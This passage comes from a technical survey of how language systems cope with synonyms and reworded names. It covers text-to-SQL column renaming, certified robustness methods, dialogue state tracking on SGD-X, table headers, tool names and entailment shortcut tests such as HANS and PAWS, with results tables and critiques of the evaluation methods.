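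This is plausible, but they did not test it. Removing the bad replacements and retraining would check it directly. An ordinary failure of the original training run would also fit the result. Synonyms from the same source did little damage in the lists, where accuracy on Spider fell by only 1.0 point. A bad synonym on a list matters only if it appears in a question, whereas one in the training data teaches the model a wrong link.

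More recent training methods also show the model wrong answers. Fu and colleagues train a model with 1.7 billion parameters to prefer a correct query to one that differs in a single place, such as one that uses a similar but wrong column. A program runs both queries on specially generated databases to check that their results differ. The model lost at most 0.6 points on three altered versions of Spider. On one of them, Spider-DK, which requires domain knowledge, systems that call a language model several times per question lost 8.8 to 12.1 points. These are good results for such a small model. To test whether the model still relies on shared words, one could restore the matching words in the schema and measure how much its accuracy rises.

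### Renaming the columns

A database's owner can also change the names that the model sees. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published EGREFINE, which chooses new column names by trying them out. It has four steps:

1. A language model looks at the schema and some sample rows and marks names that could confuse a text-to-SQL system. The program leaves out columns that link tables to each other, unless it can rename both ends together.
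2. The language model suggests three new names for each marked column.
3. Two text-to-SQL systems answer the known questions that involve the column, once with each candidate name and once with the original. The program runs their queries and compares the results with those of the reference queries. It accepts the best new name only if average accuracy rises by at least 5 points.
4. The program creates views, which are virtual tables that show the same data under the new names.

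For example, a view could give a readable name to the column `A3` in one of BIRD's databases:

```sql
CREATE VIEW district_readable AS
SELECT A3 AS region_name FROM district
```

A real view would include the other columns too. The original table stays as it was, and existing programs can go on using it.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Dr.Spider's abbreviated column names, using Qwen3.5-27B with three prompting methods. EGREFINE renamed 81 of the 1,985 columns. These are execution accuracies in percent:

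| Method | Original Spider names | Abbreviated | Language model's first choice | EGREFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| DIN-SQL | 80.4 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 |
| MAC-SQL | 63.8 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 60.2 |

Testing the names matters, because using the language model's first suggestion untested made two of the three methods perform worse than leaving the abbreviations alone. On Dr.Spider's columns renamed with synonyms, the case closest to Spider-Syn, EGREFINE raised C3's accuracy from 64.9 to 67.1 percent. On BIRD, it renamed 28 of 798 columns and gained 0.2 to 1.2 points.

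With DIN-SQL, the new names for abbreviated columns fixed 84 questions and broke 13, a split far too uneven to be explained by chance variation in the answers. But EGREFINE chose the names using the same questions that produced these scores. Each column in this benchmark has about ten relevant questions, so two systems give about 20 answers per name. One more correct answer raises the average by 5 points, which is enough for a name to pass. Some names will therefore pass by luck, and the lucky answers will also count towards the final score. EGREFINE chose these names using answers from C3 and DIN-SQL, and MAC-SQL gained only 0.6 points from them. When it used DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL instead, C3 gained 4.5 points, so the names can help a system that wasn't used to choose them, but they still need to be tested on new questions.

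Wang and colleagues tested C3 on 96 BIRD questions that the renaming procedure had never used. Accuracy rose from 47.9 to 49.0 percent, a gain of one correct answer. They call this preliminary evidence, and it is too little to rule out overfitting.

The procedure does not check that a new name is correct. EGREFINE renamed the column `A16` to `total_population` after accuracy on the affected questions rose from 0 to 25 percent, but BIRD's column descriptions identify `A16` as the number of crimes committed in 1996. A person who knows the data should therefore approve every new name. A language model can also add a short description beside each column and leave the names unchanged. In a test with C3 on the abbreviated names, descriptions alone added 1.7 points, renaming alone added 2.6, and both together added 3.9.

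Renaming doesn't change the model, so it can't remove the model's dependence on shared words. The renaming procedure may even select names because they repeat the wording of the known questions. It also needs reference queries for those questions, which a company with a new database may not have.

### What a guarantee covers

All of these repairs rely on tests, which can miss the wording that causes a failure. Certified robustness instead offers a proof that, for a given text, a model's answer stays correct under every combination of replacements from a fixed list.

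A toy program shows how such a proof works. Suppose it decides whether a two-word request is about singers or concerts. It assigns a number to each word, adds the two numbers, and answers "singers" if the sum is above 0.25. The request is "count singers", and the list allows these words:

| Original word | Allowed words and their numbers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| count | count (0.1), total (−0.1) | −0.1 to 0.1 |
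| singers | singers (0.9), vocalists (0.6), performers (0.4) | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The lowest values add up to 0.3, which is above 0.25, so this one addition proves that the program answers "singers" for all six combinations. The proof covers only the words on the list. If a user writes "artistes", which isn't on the list, and that word has the value 0.2, the sum for "total artistes" is 0.1 and the answer is wrong.

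Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). They computed lower and upper bounds for every number in the network, layer by layer, because a typical film review in their data had about 10³¹ combinations of allowed words, too many to check separately. However, the resulting ranges can be too wide. If two allowed words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the ranges also include (0, 0) and (1, 1), which belong to neither word. A network can be right for both words and still fail the proof because of one of these extra points.

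To keep the ranges narrow, Jia and colleagues added the worst possible error within them to the training objective. Their best network was then guaranteed to answer correctly for 74.2 percent of film reviews, compared with 0.1 percent for the same kind of network trained normally. Its accuracy on unchanged reviews fell from 89 to 81 percent.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses voting, which works with any model, to obtain a guarantee. The method gives each word a pool of similar words and makes many versions of the text by drawing every word at random from its pool. It then runs the model on each version and takes the most common answer.

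Suppose the pools for "singers" and "vocalists" each contain 100 words and share 90 of them. Swapping one word for the other can then change any answer's share of the vote by at most 10 percentage points. If 80 percent of the versions lead to `singer` and 15 percent to `concert`, the swap could at worst change the shares to 70 and 25 percent, and `singer` would still win. If four words can change and each pair of pools overlaps by 90 percent, the shares can move by up to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 points. `singer` could then fall to 46 percent and `concert` rise to 49, so `singer` is no longer guaranteed to win. The program estimates the shares from a sample, which leaves a small chance of error that the user can set in advance.

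Using BERT, Ye and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 87.35 percent of film reviews. The guarantee applies to the vote across runs, and a single run of the underlying model may be as fragile as before. It also covers only the synonyms in a table fixed in advance, and Ye and colleagues leave other words to future work.

These tables come from word vectors, and Chiang and Lee found that lists of this type contain few real synonyms. A guarantee may therefore cover many words that nobody would use and miss ones that people do use. Lengthening the lists can cause other problems. Jia and colleagues considered treating neighboring words, and neighbors of neighbors, as the same word, but this would have put 19,122 of 50,000 words in one group, including both "good" and "bad". When Ye and colleagues enlarged the pools from 100 words to 1,000, one network's accuracy on unchanged reviews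 fell from 88.1 to 67.5 percent.

Later work has improved the methods more than it has broadened where they apply. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds become too loose to use with BERT, and that SAFER gained some robustness but its clean accuracy fell from 96 to 82 percent. *Text-CRS* (2023) changes the random sampling so that a word's closest synonyms are drawn more often. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) limit both how fast a network's output changes and how fast that rate of change varies. This considerably raises the share of guaranteed answers, but the results are for LSTMs and convolutional networks, which are older designs. They also point out that many certified defenses assume access to the attacker's synonyms, which is often unrealistic.

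*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds on voting for large language models because voting needs only the model's answers. The method removed the less informative words from each text, made 1,000 versions of the rest by substituting similar words, and discarded versions whose meaning seemed to have drifted. With ChatGPT-3.5, it certified the answer against an average of 1.58 changed words in film-review sentences, 3.51 in news items and 1.16 in mathematical word problems.

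These guarantees are weaker than they sound. The proof assumes that the word filling a gap doesn't depend on the word removed from it, but a synonym does depend on the word it replaces. The number of certified words also depends on a stability factor between 0 and 1, and too low a value would overstate that number. The figures are therefore better read as estimates of stability. The guarantee also covers any replacement, including one that changes the meaning. In a mathematical problem, changing one number should usually change the answer, so a model that kept its answer would usually be wrong.

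*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses two lists, one of edits that keep a text's meaning and one of edits that change it. It compares the largest movement of the text's vector under the first kind of edit with the smallest movement under the second. In a question about singers, replacing "singers" with "vocalists" should move the vector less than replacing it with "concerts". Adding edits to either list cannot strengthen the guarantee, so testing a system on more words cannot make it look safer.

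For text-to-SQL, a guarantee would have to cover a whole query instead of a label. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could be useful for models that produce sequences. In practice, developers have to rely on tests to decide whether to accept a repair to a text-to-SQL system.

### Deciding whether to accept a repair

Before the repair, the tester should set aside synonyms from a source the repair won't use. If a language model wrote the synonym lists or the training questions, people who haven't seen them should write the test questions. The tester then removes any synonyms that also appear in the repair's material, and blinded readers check the rest. If the test includes a worst-case set, the program has to search again for words that make the repaired model fail. The same precaution applies to dialogue models trained on paraphrased schemas.

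The tester should also run the repaired and unrepaired systems on the original questions, and decide beforehand how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable there. Losing one point may be acceptable if most users don't know the schema, but a company whose staff use the column names every day might reject it. The tester should report both scores and the gap between them.

A third set of questions should contain near misses, words that resemble a schema name but refer to something else. In the Spider database that has both `country` and `nationality`, a question about the country where people were born must not lead to `nationality`. The tester can write these questions in pairs, one with a real synonym and one with a near miss, and count a pair as correct only if the system gets both right. A system that treats all related words as interchangeable will fail these pairs even if it does well on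 synonyms alone. The set has to be reasonably large, because if a system makes no mistakes on 200 independent near misses, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

Training and sampling both involve chance, so the tester should repeat the whole comparison, with at least five training runs for each version of a trained model. Reporting only the best run, as Gan and colleagues did in 2023, makes a model look better than it is. If a model's accuracy typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above the average, which could be more than the accuracy a repair loses on unchanged questions. The average and the spread between runs are more informative. If a repair changes only the schema, the tester can keep the model fixed and repeat the runs that involve sampling.

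Finally, the tester adds the test's own synonyms to the schema, as in multi-annotation selection, and measures accuracy again. A large gain means that the repaired model still depends on finding the same word. By this procedure, training on BERT-Attack replacements is the most convincing of the 2021 repairs. It improved accuracy on synonyms from another source and lowered accuracy on Spider by one point, and restoring the match then added only 3.7 points. The tester would still need to try the near-miss questions and repeated runs before accepting this repair.

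## Dialogue slots, table headers and tool names

A booking assistant has to connect a user's words to the inputs of a service, and an AI agent has to connect them to the names of its tools. Researchers who test these systems usually keep the user's words and reword the schema. One part of Dr.Spider, for example, renames columns. Rewording the schema takes less work than rewording the requests, because thousands of test conversations can share a few services.

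### Keeping track of a request

Dialogue state tracking means recording, after each message, what the user has asked for so far. Suppose someone tells a payment app, "I need to make a payment from my visa." The app's schema lists its intents (the things it can do) and its slots (the pieces of information it needs). One slot is `payment_method`, described as "The source of money used for making the payment", and the tracker should fill it with "credit card".

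The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) includes the schema in the tracker's input, so a tracker can in principle handle a service it has never seen. But Lee, Gupta and colleagues (2022) found in *SGD-X* that the new services resembled those in training. Of the slot names in services absent from training, 65 percent also occurred in the training schemas. The descriptions were also uniform, and those of yes-or-no slots all began with "Boolean flag" or "Whether".

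Lee and colleagues therefore had more than 400 crowd workers reword all 45 schemas. For most items, the workers saw only a description and invented a name for it, or saw only a name and wrote a description. The researchers checked the results and kept five names and five descriptions for each item. They sorted the names by how many letters differed from the original and the descriptions by how many words differed, then assembled five complete schemas, from v1, the closest to the original, to v5, the most distant. After the rewording, on average only 8 percent of the slot names in the new services appeared in the original training schemas.

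In v5, the slot `payment_method` became `money_withdrawal_source`. T5DST, a tracker built on the language model T5, then filled the slot with "app balance" instead of "credit card". Lee and colleagues suggest that "withdrawal" led the model to "balance" because both words occur in a banking schema it was trained on.

Another example from SGD-X shows how it differs from Spider-Syn. A user asks, "What will the weather in Portland be on the 14th?" T5DST found Portland when the slot was named `city` and described as "Name of the city", but left the slot empty when it was named `city_name` and described as "Name of place". The question doesn't contain "city", "name" or "place", so the new schema removed a match with the schema seen in training, not a match with the request. SGD-X therefore measures dependence on familiar schema wording as well as on words shared with the user. To separate the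 two, a researcher could compare turns in which the user repeats a word from the slot's name with turns in which the user doesn't.

### Measuring variation between versions

Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns at which every slot has the right value. One wrong slot makes the whole turn wrong. Lee and colleagues average this accuracy over the five reworded versions and add a second measure, schema sensitivity, for how much the results vary between them:

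```text
SS = (1/|T|) Σₜ (sₜ / x̄ₜ)
sₜ = √( Σₖ (xₖₜ − x̄ₜ)² / (K − 1) )
```

Here *T* is the set of turns and *K* is the number of versions. The score *xₖₜ* is 1 if the tracker gets turn *t* right with version *k*, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores over the versions is *x̄ₜ*, and *sₜ* is their standard deviation. An invented tracker with four turns and five versions gives:

| Versions in which the turn is right | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
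|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.447 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.447 | 2.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average accuracy is 50 percent, and the sensitivity is (0.56 + 2.24) / 4 = 0.70, which some papers multiply by 100. The last row divides zero by zero, which has to count as 0.

Because the sensitivity measure divides by the mean, it is hard to interpret without the accuracy beside it. A turn that is right in one version adds four times as much to the sensitivity as a turn that is right in four, although in both cases a single version disagrees with the rest. The sensitivity also rises when a tracker improves from getting a turn right in no version to getting it right in one.

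### How much dialogue trackers lose

Lee and colleagues trained two trackers on the original schemas and tested them on reworded ones. The accuracy of SGP-DST, which uses BERT, fell from 60.5 to 49.9 percent, and that of T5DST fell from 72.6 to 64.0. These are drops of 10.6 and 8.6 points. The 12 to 18 percent drop in their summary is relative to the original scores. SGP-DST lost 19.4 points on services it had seen in training and only 7.7 on new ones, as one would expect if it had learned the exact wording of the training schemas.

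In *More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking*, Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2023) report a much larger drop for T5DST, which they trained for 20,000 steps instead of 50,000. It scored 70.0 percent on the original schemas, close to the published figure, but only 50.4 percent on the reworded ones. Two training runs with similar scores on the original benchmark can therefore differ by more than 13 points on SGD-X.

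In *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling*, Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2022) left out the slot names. Their tracker, D3ST, receives a numbered list of descriptions and writes the number of each slot it fills. The numbering changes at random between training examples, so the model can't memorize it. In *Span-Selective Linear Attention Transformers for Effective and Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking*, Bebensee and Lee (2023) restricted the output further. Their tracker, SPLAT, computes a vector for each slot and each short phrase in the input, then fills the slot with the phrase whose vector matches best.

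This table compares the trackers, all trained on the original schemas only. The figures for the smallest D3ST are from Coca and colleagues.

| Tracker | Parameters | Original schemas | Average of v1 to v5 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3ST | 220 million | 69.8 | 56.5 | 13.3 |
| D3ST | 770 million | 80.0 | 75.3 | 4.7 |
| D3ST | 11 billion | 86.4 | 77.8 | 8.6 |
| SPLAT | 110 million | 80.1 | 76.0 | 4.1 |
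| SPLAT | 340 million | 85.3 | 82.8 | 2.5 |

Model size alone explains little of these losses. The largest D3ST lost more than the middle one and did slightly worse on v5 (68.9 percent against 69.1). A SPLAT model with about a thirtieth of the largest D3ST's parameters lost only 2.5 points. One possible reason for SPLAT's smaller drop is its pretraining, in which a program hid repeated phrases in Wikipedia articles and the model had to match each gap to a remaining copy of the phrase. This is good practice for matching a description to a value, whatever words the description uses. However, Bebensee and Lee measured the benefit of this pretraining only on the original schemas.

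Zhao and colleagues also trained D3ST with slot names instead of descriptions. They conclude that descriptions make the model more robust, because accuracy was higher and sensitivity lower. For the largest model, sensitivity was 0.27 with descriptions and 0.35 with names. But accuracy dropped 8.6 points from the original schemas with descriptions and 6.7 with names, so the conclusion depends on how robustness is measured.

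When the letters of every name were scrambled, the largest model unexpectedly scored higher on the reworded schemas (67.1 percent) than on the original ones (64.8 percent). Scrambled names have little meaning to lose, so rewording them does little harm. The allowed values of some slots stayed readable, which probably helped the model identify those slots. Sensitivity was nevertheless 0.51, the highest of the three for this model.

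### Training on reworded schemas

Lee and colleagues generated extra training schemas by translating the originals into Mandarin, Korean and Japanese and back. The translations introduced errors (the Korean version turned "amount" into "sheep"), but the method raised SGP-DST's accuracy on SGD-X from 49.9 to 54.1 percent and T5DST's from 64.0 to 70.8. Training on the crowd workers' schemas raised the scores to 66.2 and 73.3. Those two scores are inflated because the models had already seen the test's wording for services that occur in both training and testing.

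Coca and colleagues compared several sources of new wording for the smallest D3ST. In their method, a paraphrasing model wrote 500 candidates for each description, and a program selected five that used different words but seemed to keep the meaning. In a second paper, *Grounding Description-Driven Dialogue State Trackers with Knowledge-Seeking Turns*, Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2023) left the schemas unchanged and added to each description a question taken from conversations in the dataset. For a slot that holds a city, the question might be "In which location should I check?"

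| Training of the smallest D3ST | Original schemas | All services, v1 to v5 | New services, v1 to v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schemas only | 69.8 | 56.5 | 50.8 |
| Translation and back | 72.1 | 62.2 | 54.9 |
| Paraphrasing model | 71.2 | 63.9 | 56.6 |
| Crowd workers' schemas | 73.8 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Added questions | 75.9 | 69.5 | 63.2 |
| Added questions and slot names | 74.7 | 72.0 | 65.6 |

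The added questions worked about as well as the crowd workers' schemas. One student collected them in a day, whereas building SGD-X took about a month. A company with records of conversations about its service could easily do the same.

But this is weaker evidence that the model learned to understand new descriptions. At test time, the prompts for all five versions used questions from the same small pool for each slot. These questions still gave the model a clue to the slot's meaning when the description changed, much as the synonym lists for Spider-Syn supplied a familiar word. Testing the same trained model with the questions removed would show how much it depends on them.

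### Consistent answers can be wrong

SGD-X can also test programs that judge dialogue systems. In *SAGE*, Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026) inserted an error, such as recording a value the user never gave, into 151 of 280 turns from SGD. An evaluator had to label each of the 280 turns acceptable or faulty.

They compared three evaluators. SAGE-Core combines fixed rules with small language models, one of which checks whether the conversation supports each recorded value. The G-Eval judge asks GPT-4.1 to rate each turn from 1 to 5. The FrugalGPT judge asks a cheaper model first and passes doubtful turns to GPT-4.1. The researchers then repeated the test with the five reworded schemas. The scores are F1 for finding the faulty turns:

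| Evaluator | F1, original schemas | Average F1, v1 to v5 | Standard deviation of F1 between versions | Verdicts the same in all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE-Core | 0.864 | 0.628 | 0.002 | 99.3% |
| FrugalGPT | 0.776 or 0.789, depending on the prompt | 0.587 | 0.005 | 74.3% |
| G-Eval | 0.784 | 0.498 | 0.015 | 93.2% |

SAGE-Core gave almost the same answers with each reworded schema, but its F1 was 0.236 lower than with the original, so most of its new mistakes must be the same across the reworded versions. Schema sensitivity would miss these mistakes because Lee and colleagues calculate it from only the five reworded versions. Detecting them requires a turn-by-turn comparison with the original, as in other paired tests.

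FrugalGPT shows the opposite problem. Its verdict changed on about a quarter of the turns, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so its F1 hardly varied between versions. For a user who needs the same answer every time, individual verdicts are a better guide than the spread of the scores.

With the reworded schemas, all three evaluators also scored a lower F1 than they would have by calling every turn faulty. That strategy would find all 151 errors and raise 129 false alarms, for an F1 of 302 / 431, or 0.70, and it would be perfectly consistent.

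Khoury and colleagues attribute SAGE-Core's loss to the model that checks values, which becomes less confident when slot names are unfamiliar. This explains why that model would miss errors, but not why the loss is nearly equal in all five versions. The versions get steadily less like the original, and the 770-million-parameter D3ST's score fell from 79.9 percent on v1 to 69.1 percent on v5. SAGE-Core's nearly constant loss may have a cause unrelated to the words, such as a difference in how the program handled the replaced schemas. Running the original schema through the same replacement procedure would test this.

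### Table headers

When a system answers questions about a table, it can find the right column from its header or its contents. If "second place" replaces "runner-up" as the header, the column still lists the losing finalists. The correct answer also stays the same, because it is a value from the table or a calculation on such values.

*RobuT* applies this test to 4,185 questions about Wikipedia tables. The figures are the percentage of right answers before and after annotators renamed headers with synonyms, and the surviving share:

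| Model | Original headers | Synonyms | Drop in points | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 44.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 81.1% |
| TableFormer | 47.0 | 41.1 | 5.9 | 83.2% |
| TAPEX | 54.3 | 48.4 | 5.9 | 84.6% |
| OmniTab | 58.5 | 54.0 | 4.5 | 88.0% |
| GPT-3 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 1.8 | 90.7% |

The first four are small models fine-tuned on questions of this kind. GPT-3 had only two worked examples, so it had less opportunity to learn the dataset's patterns. But its result comes from a sample of 200 questions, so the 1.8-point difference is about four answers and could easily be due to chance.

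Shuffling the rows, which changes no words, did more damage than synonyms and lowered TAPEX's score by 11.2 points. The researchers had noticed that answers in the dataset often come from the first three or last two rows, so a model can learn to favor those rows. A table model can therefore be fragile for reasons unrelated to vocabulary.

The researchers also had GPT-3 write renamed headers for training. Training on these raised accuracy on the annotators' synonyms from 38.5 to 42.4 percent for TAPAS and from 48.4 to 52.5 percent for TAPEX. However, training on all kinds of altered examples together lowered accuracy on the unaltered questions by about 2 points. Two raters scored a sample of GPT-3's header synonyms, and 90.0 percent averaged at least 4 out of 5, compared with 95.5 percent for the annotators'. A hundred cost about $1.50 from GPT-3 and $60 from the annotators.

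### Tool names

A language model that can call tools receives a list of functions, each with a name, a description and parameters. It has to choose a function and fill in the parameters. Schlapbach (2026), in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, points out that this is nearly the same task as dialogue state tracking. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Its tools correspond to intents in SGD, and the tools' parameters correspond to slots.

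Evidence about synonyms is much thinner here. Most of the experiments replace tool names with meaningless labels, which is closer to a database column called `A12` than to a change from "singer" to "vocalist". Their results depend mainly on what else the model can read:

- *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with labels such as `func_7` and made the parameter names uninformative too. Performance fell by about 3 percent on a collection with detailed descriptions of 1,200 functions. On two collections of more generic tools, whose descriptions are harder to interpret, it fell almost to zero.
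- *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) tested an agent that fixes software which fails to compile. Hiding the tool names lowered its success rate only from 74.0 to 73.5 percent, but hiding keywords in the descriptions lowered it to 63.4.
- *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) gave 15 tools numbered labels and kept their descriptions. Accuracy fell from 100 to 80 percent for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B and stayed at 100 for Qwen 3 4B.

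A good description can therefore replace an informative name, at least for some models. So a test that changes only the names may find no drop in performance, because the model uses the descriptions, which may still contain the user's words.

*TabAgent* (2026) is an exception because it measures the effect of real synonyms, though on a small classifier that shortlists tools for an agent. The classifier uses each tool's name and a record of how often agents have used the tool. Replacing names with synonyms lowered the score of 79.3 by only 0.1 points when each tool kept its record, but by 43.0 points when renaming cut the tool off from its record. Lost records could therefore cause most of the damage in an ordinary software update. But random labels also cut tools off from their records, and they lowered the score by only 24.1 points. Synonyms might do more damage because a tool's new name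 can resemble another tool's name, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

*EO-Gym* (2026), a benchmark for analyzing satellite images, shows how hard it is to write a fair test. It replaces the first word of each tool's name, so `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. This change can reveal whether a model has memorized the old name, but it hardly tests word matching, because a user would ask about vegetation and that word is still in the new name. The benchmark also replaces "zoom" with "widen", which is wrong if the tool zooms in.

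*AgentRobustBench* (2026) rewords descriptions and has a judge rate whether the meaning survives. Changing "Predicts the ages" to "Estimates the ages" passes. In another case, a parameter originally meant the time a car takes to reach a given final speed, but the new description gives the time to reach its maximum speed, so a model would be right to fill in a different number.

Shared words may also matter less for tool names than for column names, because users tend to say what they want done, not which function should do it. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026) masked tool names throughout a standard benchmark and found 3,220 mentions in the documentation but only six in users' requests. The masking program could miss brand names that are also ordinary words, so the true number may be higher.

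In *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), misleading or incomplete tool results hurt the performance of current tool-calling models more than any other change, including changes to tool names. The benchmark tested seven models on 15,456 tasks, changing the tools' names and descriptions in some, and the requests, results or running conditions in others. Its scoring method would suit a synonym test well because it traces each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. If a model chooses the wrong tool and then fills in the wrong parameters, the failure counts as a wrong choice of tool.

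Developers can also rename tools to help a model. The method in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) picks names that likely appeared in the model's pretraining data, such as `ascii_converter` in place of `Figlet`. Three people with software development experience compared old and new names for 199 tools. They preferred the new name in over half of their responses and the old one in about 10 percent. Some new names were worse, such as `compare_options`, which replaced `ProductComparison` but doesn't indicate what the tool compares. If another tool on the list compares insurance plans, a model could confuse the two.

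## Entailment, retrieval, long documents and general benchmarks

Many language systems match one text against another, with no fixed list of names. A program may have to decide whether one sentence follows from another, find the passage that answers a question, or locate one relevant sentence in a book. Shared words are useful evidence in all these tasks, but they sometimes point the wrong way. Here are four sentences that a program might compare with "The doctor paid the actor":

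| Sentence | Shared words | Same meaning? | Verdict from counting shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor was paid by the doctor | many | yes | right |
| The physician gave the performer his wages | few | yes | wrong |
| The actor paid the doctor | many | no | wrong |
| The judge slept | few | no | right |

A synonym test uses pairs that change the words but keep the meaning, like the one about the physician. The opposite test keeps the words but changes the meaning, as in "The actor paid the doctor". Both tests are necessary because a model could pass the first by calling every pair a match, or the second by calling none a match.

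### Shared words with a different meaning

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true. MNLI is a standard training set for it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training examples whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in 2,158 of them and doesn't in 261. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise only, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". A model can therefore learn a separate rule about negation and keep relying on shared words everywhere else.

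To test for this shortcut, they generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, from templates. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but only half follow from it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor". Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the hypothesis followed. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10 percent in most cases, although guessing would give 50 percent. BERT got 0 percent on pairs in which the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object.

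BERT does well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, such as subject-verb agreement. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute much of the failure to the training data. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set made the failure less severe.

Paraphrase detection has the same weakness. Quora Question Pairs, a training set of about 400,000 pairs of questions, has only about 1,000 pairs with the same words in a different order, and 80 percent of those are paraphrases. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced 108,463 pairs with nearly the same words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". A program swapped words of the same type and kept the new sentence if a language model gave it about the same probability as the original. To get more paraphrases, the researchers also translated sentences into German and back.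 Five people judged each swapped pair, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed.

BERT trained on the Quora pairs scored over 90 percent on Quora's test questions but 33 percent on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only 31 percent of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than it would have by labeling every pair a paraphrase. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its PAWS score to 85 percent. A model that ignores word order learned almost nothing from the same pairs.

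*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) takes premises from SNLI, an entailment collection based on image captions, and replaces one word or short phrase in each. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar", which contradicts the original if both sentences describe the same moment. Three models trained on SNLI scored 22.3 to 32.8 points lower on these pairs than on the original ones, although people found the new pairs easier.

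The models correctly labeled 86.1 to 99.7 percent of the 894 pairs that replaced a word with a synonym, such as "happy" with "joyful". These scores don't show that the models knew the synonyms, because all the other words in the two sentences match, and a model that ignored the new word would also answer "entailment". Glockner and colleagues explain the high scores this way. In text-to-SQL, one noun is often the only link to a table, so replacing it can remove the whole match. A synonym test for entailment or paraphrase has to replace most of the words to have the same effect. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) does this by looking for paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

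One of the three models, ESIM, also seems to have learned contradictions one word pair at a time. It got 40.2 percent of test examples right when the two words had never formed a contradiction in training, and 98.5 percent when they had done so at least 100 times.

### Larger models and longer training

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, trained models of different sizes on MNLI and tested them on HANS pairs after one pass through the training data and after six. They repeated each training run six times and took the median. The last column here averages the two before it, which gives the approximate accuracy on all the HANS pairs they used:

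| Model | Passes | MNLI | HANS, shared words point to the right answer | HANS, shared words mislead | Average on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50 |
| BERT base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 53 |
| BERT large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59 |
| BERT large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75 |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 91 |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96 |

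MNLI scores hardly reflect these differences. With longer training, BERT large gained 0.9 points on MNLI and 40.4 on the misleading pairs.

Bandel and colleagues measure a model's dependence on shared words by the gap in its accuracy between HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the right answer and pairs where it misleads. Longer training cut this gap for BERT base from 93.7 points to 18.5 but raised its average accuracy only from 50 to 53 percent, so the model relied less on the shortcut without learning much to replace it. RoBERTa large improved on the misleading pairs and lost almost nothing on the others, which is much better evidence that it learned the task.

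The benefits were smaller on other tasks. The best model still labeled more than half of the PAWS question pairs with different meanings as paraphrases. In a test of whether a passage answers a question, a larger ELECTRA model had about half the gap of the smaller one, but six passes gave nearly the same result as one.

Bandel and colleagues think the larger models' advantage comes from pretraining. These models were only slightly better than the smaller ones at predicting ordinary sentences but considerably better at predicting improbable ones. Less than 0.1 percent of MNLI's training examples contradict the shortcut, so a model has to learn from rare cases to overcome it.

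### Entailment results from 2025 and 2026

Some fine-tuned models in recent papers still fail HANS almost completely. The baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answer "entailment" for 94.7 percent of the pairs, so they can get at most 55.3 percent right. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the input overcorrected this, and the models answered "not entailment" for about 87 percent of the pairs.

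Prompted language models do much better on entailment in general, but their accuracy also tends to fall when the two sentences share fewer words. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, had a language model rewrite sentences with metaphors as literal ones. One might expect literal sentences to be easier, but Qwen2.5-72B did worse on all five collections. The edit distance in this table is the average number of letters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the premise into the hypothesis:

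| Collection | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Edit distance, original | Edit distance, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPLI | 95.0 | 87.6 | 12.4 | 35.2 |
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4 | 88.6 | 6.1 | 24.2 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2 | 80.6 | 27.3 | 36.3 |
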